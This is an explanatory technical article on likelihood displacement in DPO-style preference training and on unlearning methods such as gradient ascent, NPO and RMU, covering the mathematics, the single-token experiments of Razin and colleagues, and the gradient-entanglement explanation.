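# Likelihood displacement in preference optimisation and in the unlearning of hazardous knowledge

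## What do preference training and unlearning do to a model's probabilities?

Likelihood displacement is a side effect of preference training, in which developers train a language model to favour one answer to a prompt over another. The training widens the gap in probability between the two answers, but the favoured answer often becomes less likely too, and probability moves to answers that nobody chose. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Machine unlearning, a related technique, deliberately lowers the probability of selected text to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material from a model that has already learned it. Some unlearning methods are mathematically similar to preference training, which raises the question of whether they move probability in the same way.

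### From logits to the probability of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and whatever part of the response already exists, the network computes a vector of numbers, the hidden embedding. A matrix with one row per token then converts this vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, its probability is

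$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now lower the first logit to 0 and leave the other two alone: the probabilities become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The second token has more than doubled in probability although its own score is what it was.

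A response is a sequence of tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of those before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_{<k}$ the part of the response before token $k$, and $\theta$ the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. If a response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its probability is about 0.00003. Researchers therefore work with the log probability, the natural logarithm of this product, which equals the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. For this response, it is about −10.5. A log probability is never above zero and has no lower limit.

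As with single tokens, the probabilities of all possible finite responses to a prompt sum to one, unless some probability leaks away to texts that never end. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) proved in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* that many popular families of language model do not leak in this way. So if training lowers the probability of one response, other responses must together gain exactly as much. The rule fixes only the total gain. A lost probability of 0.2 could spread over millions of responses, each gaining too little to notice, or it could go to a single sentence that the model then produces one time in five.

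### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Preference training usually comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, developers collect good answers and adjust the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what they want. The SFT loss is the negative log probability of the good answer, so a lower loss means a more probable answer. In preference training, the loss can fall without the good answer becoming more probable.

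Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$, one preferred ($y^+$) and one dispreferred ($y^-$). In the standard procedure, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes, developers sample two answers from the SFT model and ask people which is better. Data that come from the model being trained are called on-policy. Developers also reuse existing collections of answers from other sources, which are called off-policy data.

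The older way to use these pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes two steps. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people like, and then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, does without the reward model. They start from the fact that the penalised problem has an exact solution,

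$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

in which $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. One can turn this equation round and write the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

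The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choices between two options. On this account people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two rewards counts, and the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What is left is a loss that involves only the language model and its reference:

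$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The first logarithm is positive if the preferred response is now more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if it is less likely. The second makes the same comparison for the dispreferred response. Applying $\sigma$ to their difference, scaled by $\beta$, gives the probability that the model would rank the pair as people did. The negative logarithm of that probability is small when the probability is close to one, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all pairs in the data.

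Some rearrangement shows what this loss leaves open. Write $m_\theta$ for the margin, the log probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred response, and $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the same quantity under the reference model. The loss on one pair is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

The reference model is frozen, so $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a constant and the loss depends only on the margin. The loss stays the same if both log probabilities fall by the same amount, and it decreases if both fall but the dispreferred one falls further. Razin and colleagues show that several alternatives to DPO, including IPO and SLiC, use losses of the same form. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes this as a fault of margin losses in general, which under-specify what should happen to each response individually.

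Neither the gradient nor the reference model in DPO ensures that the preferred response keeps its probability. The gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the parameters, contains one term that raises the probability of the preferred response and another that lowers that of the dispreferred response, which is how Rafailov and colleagues explain the method. But both terms act on the same parameters at the same time, so their net effect can be to lower the preferred response's probability. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the reference model implicitly builds the limit on drift into the loss. That is true of the problem from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. In the loss on a given pair, however, the reference model supplies one constant, which affects how strongly the loss rewards a wider margin but does not hold the preferred response's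 probability at any particular level.

Suppose a prompt's preferred answer starts with a probability of 0.40 and its dispreferred answer with 0.20, which leaves 0.40 for all other answers. Training then lowers the preferred answer to 0.20 and the dispreferred answer to 0.02. The margin rises from $\log(0.40/0.20)=0.69$ to $\log(0.20/0.02)=2.30$. If the reference model is the starting model and $\beta$ is 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62. (The initial loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2$, which equals the initial margin only by coincidence.) The model has improved by the measure that training uses, but the preferred answer is half as likely as before, and the total probability of all other answers has risen from 0.40 to 0.78. The table compares this outcome with another that has the same margin.

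| | Start | Preferred answer falls | Preferred answer rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Dispreferred answer | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| All other answers | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Margin | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The last column shows what most people would expect preference training to do. The column before it shows likelihood displacement, in which the log probability of the preferred response falls while the loss also falls. The DPO loss is the same for both columns. A margin of 2.30 means that the preferred answer is ten times as likely as the dispreferred one, so its probability can be anything from just above zero to 10/11, or about 0.91. The value a model reaches depends on its parameters and data, not on the loss alone.

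### Unlearning as half of a preference pair

Unlearning begins with a model that has learned something it should not have. The developers divide the examples into a forget set, whose influence they want to remove, and a retain set, on which the model should behave as before. The ideal result is the retrained model, which is the one they would have got by training from scratch without the forget set. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define the task as finding the output distribution closest to that of the retrained model. This standard is demanding because it specifies a probability for every response, including the wrong answers that a model without the knowledge would give. Retraining a large model is usually far too expensive, so the methods in use rely on losses that do not involve the retrained model.

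The simplest of them is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards. It takes the usual loss on the forget set and maximises it, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The idea behind gradient ascent is that if training on certain examples put the knowledge in, reversing the training steps on them should take it out. But the log probability of an example can fall without limit, so the loss has no minimum where training would stop. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) analyse a simple classifier and find that the update from an example stays about the same size even after the model has stopped predicting it. In their experiments with language models, gradient ascent on its own soon ruined general performance and reduced the output to gibberish.

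A common remedy is to add a term for the retain set. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, tested as a baseline, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GradDiff}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{retain}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, which is the ordinary training loss on examples worth keeping (the retain set). Maini and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight. The second term protects the model's answers to retain-set prompts but does not directly affect those to forget-set prompts. On forget-set prompts, the first term lowers the probability of one response, so the probability of at least one other response must rise.

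Negative preference optimisation (NPO) comes straight out of DPO. Zhang and colleagues observe that an example in the forget set resembles a preference pair with one half missing: there is a response the model should not give, and no response it should give in its place. They therefore delete the preferred term from the DPO loss and keep the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\left[\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

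The reference model here is the model before unlearning, and the factor $2/\beta$ only sets the scale. In the second form, the ratio inside the brackets cannot go below zero, so the loss cannot either, and an example's effect on the update weakens once the model has largely forgotten it. This is the main difference from gradient ascent, although the gradient of NPO becomes that of gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero.

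If the dispreferred answer from the earlier example is placed in a forget set and its probability again falls from 0.20 to 0.02, the gradient ascent loss improves from −1.61 to −3.91, and the NPO loss, with $\beta$ at 0.1, improves from 13.86 to 11.69. The other 0.18 of probability moves to other responses to the same prompt, and neither loss has a term that specifies which ones. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) lists it as a feature of NPO that nobody needs to specify what the model should answer instead. This saves the work of writing good replacement answers, but it also leaves open where the probability goes. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same constraint, which is that softmax makes the probabilities sum to one, so lowering the target's likelihood must raise the likelihood of some alternative.

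The alternatives matter because a loss of this kind acts on an exact string of tokens, whereas the developers want to remove a fact. The data of Maini and colleagues include a fictitious author, Carmen Montenegro, who writes historical fiction, and the forget set contains one sentence with this fact. A paraphrase that gives historical fiction as her main genre is a different string with its own probability, which the loss does not include. Lowering the probability of the first sentence may well lower that of the paraphrase too, since both depend on the same parameters, but the loss would be the same if the paraphrase had become more likely. Maini and colleagues also tried a method that specifies a replacement, training the model to answer questions from the forget set with some version of "I do not know".

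When DPO lowers the probability of the preferred response, the model becomes less likely to produce something the developers wanted to keep. Unlearning is meant to lower the probability of its target, so that fall is not a sign of trouble. A comparison of the two therefore has to focus on which outputs become more likely.

Some unlearning methods do not act directly on output probabilities. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which targets hazardous knowledge by changing the model's internal representations. RMU pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards a fixed random vector on hazardous text, while keeping them close to their original values on harmless text. Its loss does not include the probability of any response, so the probabilities of answers change only indirectly, through the damage to the representations.

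Researchers judge all these methods mainly on three benchmarks, which *K-Bench* (2026) describes as dominant. TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, tests whether a model can forget some of 200 fictitious authors, each the subject of 20 question-and-answer pairs, and still answer questions about the rest. MUSE, by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), tests the removal of BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books against six criteria, from word-for-word copying to the model's usefulness afterwards. WMDP uses several thousand multiple-choice questions to test how much hazardous knowledge a model has in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security.

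The benchmarks also differ in how the material got into the model. For TOFU and MUSE, researchers add it by fine-tuning, and they can produce a retrained model with little compute by repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that in WMDP experiments, the knowledge comes from the model's general training. Producing a retrained model would then require repeating that training without the hazardous material.

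## Does preference training lower the probability of preferred answers?

Preference training often lowers the probability of preferred answers, but it raises it for some models and datasets. In several experiments, the probability rises in the first steps of training and falls later, so the result also depends on when it is measured.

### What counts as displacement

Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement by comparing a model before and after training. Write $\theta_{\mathrm{init}}$ for its parameters at the start, $\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}$ for those at the end and $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of preference pairs. Provided that training has reduced the loss, displacement has occurred if

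$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}}(y^+\mid x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{init}}}(y^+\mid x)$$

Under this definition, the mean log probability of the preferred responses is lower after training than before. A second version applies the same test to a single pair. The condition on the loss excludes runs in which training failed, such as those where too high a learning rate damages the model and makes everything in the data less likely.

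The two versions can give different results. Suppose two preferred responses both start with a log probability of −20, and training takes one to −10 and the other to −28. The mean rises from −20 to −19, so the dataset shows no displacement, although the second pair does. The mean also gives great weight to responses the model would hardly ever produce. A fall in probability from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-14}$ takes 9.2 off the sum of log probabilities, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 takes off only 1.1, but a user would notice only the second fall.

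Whether displacement does harm depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues call it benign if these are as good as the preferred response, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as responses that mean the opposite. A shift towards slightly worse answers fits neither label. The size of the fall in the preferred response's probability does not show which kind of displacement has occurred, so one has to find the responses that gained and judge them. This is hard for long answers because there are far too many candidates, but for single-token answers one can check the whole vocabulary.

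### The first reports

Several groups saw the effect before it had a name. Pal and colleagues described it in *Smaug* in February 2024. According to *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, they found that the log probability of the preferred response fell during DPO when the two responses in each pair differed by only a few edits.

Three more reports followed in April. In *From r to Q* (2024), Rafailov, the first author of the original DPO paper, and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They tracked each response's implicit reward, which starts at zero and is the term $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in the DPO loss. When they ran SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell while the gap between them grew. Without SFT, the implicit reward of the preferred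 responses stayed above zero. They argued that the decline should be expected, because any change to the model lowers the average log probability of responses sampled from the reference model, and SFT on the preferred responses trains the reference model to produce responses like them.

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), Pang and colleagues also found that the log probability of preferred solutions declined during DPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, especially if the model had first gone through SFT on those solutions.

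The third report contained both outcomes. Tajwar and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, measured log probabilities on pairs held out of training. With Pythia-1.4B and the AlpacaFarm preference data, both responses lost probability throughout training. With Mistral-7B and the UltraFeedback data, the preferred response gained probability and the dispreferred one lost it. They attributed the difference to the larger model and to the data, since an UltraFeedback pair may contain one answer from GPT-4 and one from the weaker GPT-3.5, which makes the two easier to tell apart. In a toy problem with ten-token responses and a vocabulary of 100, the preferred responses gained probability when there were few prompts and lost it when there were many.

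By mid-2024 there were several possible explanations for why preference training lowers the probability of preferred answers: the SFT phase, the number of training examples, a lack of model capacity, and long responses that share most of their tokens. Razin and colleagues then designed an experiment to remove as many of these factors as possible.

### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues took 1,000 statements about whether the ends justify the means from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model can agree or disagree with. Each prompt asked the model whether it would say one of these statements, and the answer was a single token, such as Yes, Sure, No or Never. They first put each of OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B through one round of SFT, with the correct answer to each prompt picked at random from several tokens of roughly the right meaning. They then ran DPO for 100 steps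 on one prompt with one pair of tokens.

Each combination of model and pair was run ten times, with a different prompt each time. Runs in which the loss rose at any step were discarded, leaving at least five in each case. The table gives the average fall in the preferred token's probability and the notable tokens whose probability rose. An underscore marks a leading space, because the models treat "Yes" with and without one as different tokens.

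| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Fall of the preferred token | Gaining tokens with a similar meaning | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | `_Yes`, `_yes` | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | `_No` | `Yes`, `_Yes`, `_yes` |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | `_Yes`, `_yes` | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | `no`, `_No` | `yes`, `Yeah` |
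| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | `yes`, `_yes`, `_Yes` | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | `sure`, `_Sure` | `Maybe`, `No`, `Never` |

Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering "Yes", the largest fall in the table, but this is harmless because the probability went to other spellings of the same word. The result for OLMo-1B, which was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", is alarming. Both answers reject the statement, yet the training made the model more likely to accept it. Across the table, answers opposite in meaning to the preferred one gained probability only where the preferred and dispreferred tokens were close in meaning.

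The step-by-step figures from the same experiment make the catastrophic shift in OLMo-1B look less alarming, because it was temporary. After five steps of training on No over Never, "Yes" was among the three tokens with the largest gains in all eight remaining runs, with an average gain of 0.40. By step 25, `_no` had the largest gain, at 0.90, and at step 100 `_no` and `_No` together held most of the probability. Only a developer who stopped training early would have ended up with a model that agreed with the statement. The shift was also rarer in the other two models than the table suggests. For Gemma-2B, `yes` was among the top three gainers at step 5 in two runs out of ten, and `Yeah` in one. For Llama-3-8B, "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were each among the top three in one run out of five.

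The falls in the table are the largest drops Razin and colleagues found between any earlier and any later training step, not the changes from start to finish. In the first row, their figures imply that the probability of "Yes" began at about 0.09, climbed to 0.96 within a few steps and finished at 0.27, three times its initial level. The preferred token also finished well above its initial probability for Gemma-2B on both pairs and for Llama-3-8B on Sure over Yes, with average gains of between 0.71 and 0.86. By the start-to-finish definition, four of the six cases therefore show no displacement on average. They still show that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer for part of training while the loss keeps falling, which is enough to test the earlier explanations.

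Training used a single prompt and one-token responses, so the drops cannot have come from competition between training examples, response length or shared wording. Limited capacity is also an unlikely cause, since a model with eight billion parameters had only one answer to learn. To test the role of SFT, Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment on models that had skipped it. The preferred token's probability still fell in every case, although by less in four of the six. Catastrophic shifts still occurred too, and in seven of ten runs of Gemma-2B trained to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" was among the three tokens that had gained the most probability at step 5. The oddest result came from Llama-3-8B trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", where the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.99 to almost zero. By step 25 nearly all the probability had moved to `_certain`, and by step 100 it was back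 on "Sure".

They also replaced DPO with IPO, another margin loss. OLMo-1B, trained to prefer "No" over "Never", behaved much as before, with the probability of "No" falling from 0.88 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rising. In the other five cases, the preferred answer's probability fell by only 0.01 to 0.25. The comparison is imperfect because IPO was unstable at the original learning rate and they had to cut the rate to a tenth.

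So none of the causes proposed earlier is necessary for a drop, though each may make one worse. The toy problem of Tajwar and colleagues suggests that the number of prompts can have this effect. Razin and colleagues instead attribute the drops to the geometry of the model's internal vectors.

### When the preferred answer gains

The clearest counterexample comes from TL;DR, the summarisation dataset on which *From r to Q* reported a decline. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* shows two training runs on this dataset, with log probabilities measured on an evaluation set. In one run, both the preferred and the dispreferred summaries became less likely, while in the other both became more likely, especially towards the end. The margin grew in both runs, and within each run the two log probabilities rose and fell together from step to step.

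In the second run, training lowered the loss but made the dispreferred answer more likely. This is not displacement, but developers do not want it either, because the dispreferred answer may be unsafe.

Preference training can also raise the probability of a preferred single-token answer. In another experiment from *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, GPT-2 learned to label the sentiment of tweets as "Positive" or "Negative". DPO raised the log probability of the correct answer when it was only the label, but lowered it when the same words followed both labels. The drops that Razin and colleagues found with single-token answers can therefore occur in such a simple setting, but not with every model and pair of tokens.

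Razin and colleagues also trained models on more ordinary data, using subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback chosen by how similar the two responses were. When similarity was measured by edit distance, or by comparing the model's final internal vectors for the two responses, the mean log probability of the preferred responses rose for almost every subset, and the few falls were small. Severe displacement occurred only in subsets chosen with their own similarity measure, the CHES score. However, each run lasted only 16 steps (one pass over 512 pairs in batches of 32), and in the single-token experiment the preferred token was often still gaining probability at that stage. Longer training on the same subsets might have produced more or larger falls.

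A fall in the probability of preferred answers does not necessarily make the model worse. *AIPO* (2024) describes a variant of DPO that trains a model in several rounds on responses it has generated itself. The log probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell, yet the model's performance improved. The probability likely moved to answers at least as good as the preferred ones, although the model may have done badly on some prompts despite its better overall score. Razin and colleagues similarly infer from DPO's success in general instruction-following that displacement there may often be benign.

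### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work still finds the effect in language models. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirms that the preferred and rejected responses can both become less likely, with probability moving to responses outside the preference data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report the effect and describes it as a tendency of DPO to take both probabilities to zero. That is a stronger claim than the definition above, which also covers a preferred answer whose probability drops from 0.40 to 0.20 and stays there.

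Much of this evidence comes from small models. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), for example, shows the log probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers falling in Pythia-410M after the switch from SFT to DPO, on a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. The evidence for more recent model families is less direct. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues call displacement a critical issue for DPO and related methods. They test their own alternative on models including Qwen3 and Gemma-3, and the changes they measure in the likelihoods of individual pairs are consistent with the method reducing displacement. The newer families are therefore plausibly affected, but these results don't establish how strongly ordinary DPO affects them.

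*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that a model's accuracy at ranking pairs also depends only on relative probabilities, so high accuracy does not show whether training lowered the probability of the preferred answers.

No single figure describes the size of the effect, partly because log probabilities add up over the length of a response. If each token of a 100-token answer drops from a probability of 0.90 to 0.88, the log probability of the whole answer falls by about 2.2, making that exact answer roughly a tenth as likely as before. Few readers would notice a difference in the text. The probability falls of 0.6 or more in the single-token experiment are much easier to notice, because the token is the entire answer.

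This problem of scale affects the main evidence from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained InternVL3, an open model of this kind, on about 320,000 preference pairs. For image descriptions, GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers with full access to the image. InternVL3 wrote the dispreferred ones, sometimes without the image, so that they would contain invented details. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred answers rose at first, then dropped markedly after about step 1,000. It ended near +2, and the implicit reward of the dispreferred answers fell to about −25.

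In Huang and colleagues' results, the preferred answers became less probable after an early peak, as "Yes" did in OLMo-1B, but finished more probable than they started. Huang and colleagues present this as likelihood displacement and write that the probability of both answers collapses, which is a stronger claim than their numbers support. An implicit reward of +2 with $\beta$ at 0.1 means that the log probability of the preferred answer was 20 higher than under the reference model. Over an answer of 200 tokens, the probability of each token was about 10% higher on average.

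The decline may still have done harm. Huang and colleagues argue that as the model becomes less certain about the image, it relies more on patterns common in text, and so describes objects that are not there. On POPE, a test for invented objects, the 14-billion-parameter model's score fell from 88.48 before DPO to 86.89 after it. Their modified loss, which weakens the downward push on the dispreferred answer once the margin is large enough, kept the preferred reward near +10 and raised the score to 89.22. This result fits their explanation, but the modified loss also suppressed the dispreferred answers less, leaving their reward at about −20, so the experiment does not show that the change in the preferred answers alone improved the score. Standard DPO also improved the same model's score on MM-IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions about images, from 0.480 to 0.500. The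 preference data are proprietary, so other groups cannot repeat the experiment exactly.

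## Why does the preferred answer lose probability?

A margin loss constrains only the difference between the log probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred answers, so whether the preferred answer becomes less likely depends on how each training step changes the parameters that both answers share. If both answers rely on those parameters in similar ways, lowering the probability of the dispreferred answer also lowers that of the preferred one, sometimes by more than the rest of the step raises it.

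### One training step

The gradient of a response's log probability contains one number for each parameter: the rate at which the log probability changes when that parameter changes. Write $g^+$ for the gradient of the preferred response and $g^-$ for that of the dispreferred one. One step of DPO on a single pair changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = C\,(g^+-g^-),\qquad C=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

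where $\eta$ is the learning rate. $C$ is always positive and shrinks as the margin grows, so it affects how far the parameters move but not in which direction.

For a small step, the change in a log probability is roughly the inner product of its gradient with $\Delta\theta$. An inner product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. It is positive when the vectors point in similar directions and zero when they are at right angles. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* derives the two changes this way:

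$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\approx C\left(\lVert g^+\rVert^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\approx C\left(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\lVert g^-\rVert^2\right)$$

As intended, the $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ term raises the preferred response's probability and the $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ term lowers the dispreferred response's. The inner product $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ makes each response's change depend on the other's gradient, which the paper calls gradient entanglement. When the inner product is positive, it counteracts both effects, lowering the preferred response's probability and raising the dispreferred response's. The margin still grows because its change is $C\lVert g^+-g^-\rVert^2$, which is never negative.

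This leaves three possible outcomes. The table gives the condition for each, with an example.

| Outcome | Condition | Example: $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$, $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$, $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred rises, dispreferred falls | Inner product below both squared lengths | 1, 4, 0.5 | $+0.5C$ | $-3.5C$ | $+4C$ |
| Both fall | Inner product between $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ and the larger $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ | 1, 4, 1.5 | $-0.5C$ | $-2.5C$ | $+2C$ |
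| Both rise | Inner product between $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ and the larger $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ | 4, 1, 1.5 | $+2.5C$ | $+0.5C$ | $+2C$ |

In the example where both responses become less likely, the update raises the preferred response's log probability by $C$ and lowers it by $1.5C$, for a net drop of $0.5C$. The dispreferred response's log probability drops by $2.5C$, so the margin still grows by $2C$. The preferred response cannot fall while the dispreferred one rises, because that would shrink the margin.

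The preferred response can lose probability only if the dispreferred gradient $g^-$ is longer than the preferred gradient $g^+$ and the cosine of the angle between them exceeds $\lVert g^+\rVert/\lVert g^-\rVert$. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so if $g^+$ and $g^-$ are equally long, the preferred response cannot lose probability, however similar the gradients are. In the example, $g^+$ has length 1 and $g^-$ has length 2, so the threshold is 0.5, and the cosine of 0.75 exceeds it.

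*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* reports that the dispreferred answer's gradient is often larger in practice than the preferred answer's. This may be because the softmax makes the gradient on a token's own logit proportional to one minus the token's probability, so tokens that are already probable contribute little. A dispreferred answer that is longer than the preferred one, or whose tokens are less probable, will tend to have the larger gradient, and DPO lowers the dispreferred answer's probability further as training goes on.

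*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a clear example of both answers losing probability. In its experiment, GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 pairs of helpful and harmless answers for 1,000 passes through the data. The average log probability of the preferred answers fell from −247.2 to −308.3 and that of the dispreferred answers from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap widened from 11.7 to 128.6. A thousand passes is extreme, but the average for the preferred answers had already fallen by 33 by the hundredth pass.

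DPO weights both gradients equally. Other margin losses follow equations of the same form but weight the terms differently, and *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) uses this form as a general template.

### Why the gradients of two answers overlap

A response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so its gradient is also a sum over tokens. The inner product of two responses' gradients is therefore a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from each response. Two ten-token answers have 100 such pairs, most of which have little to do with what makes one answer better.

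Competition between two different tokens for the same position does not by itself make the preferred token lose probability. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* proves this for a simplified model in which training changes only the output matrix and the hidden embedding $h$ stays fixed. If the model spreads its probability equally over $M$ tokens, the inner product of the two log-probability gradients is $-\lVert h\rVert^2/M$ and both squared lengths are $\frac{M-1}{M}\lVert h\rVert^2$. Substituting these into the equations shows that the log-probability changes by $+C\lVert h\rVert^2$ for the preferred token and $-C\lVert h\rVert^2$ for the dispreferred one, as intended.

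The tokens that the two answers share are more of a problem. Suppose the preferred answer is "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the dispreferred answer has "negative" instead of "positive". DPO pushes the probability of "sentiment" up after "positive" and down after "negative". Because the two contexts are so alike, each push affects both. The pushes need not cancel, because each is stronger when the model gives the word a lower probability. If the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.95 after "positive" and 0.90 after "negative", the upward push on its logit is 0.05 and the downward push is 0.10, so the word loses probability in both contexts.

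The paper proves a general version of this for answers that differ in one token. Like *Smaug* (Pal et al.), it assumes that the model predicts the shared later tokens at least as confidently after the preferred token as after the dispreferred one. To first order, the tokens before the difference then keep the same probability, the differing token becomes more likely, and the tokens after it become less likely, so the preferred answer loses more probability when the shared ending is longer.

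This also suggests why preferred answers often rise before they fall. If a push on one context acts fully on the other, and "sentiment" has only one rival token, "sentiment" loses $0.005C$ per step. The differing word, "positive", gains $C(1 - p_{\text{positive}} + p_{\text{negative}})$. When both probabilities are 0.5, this gain is $C$, far more than the shared ending loses. Once "positive" has reached 0.99 and "negative" has dropped to 0.005, the gain is only $0.015C$. Five shared words that each lose $0.005C$ then lose more in total than "positive" gains, so the preferred answer becomes less likely.

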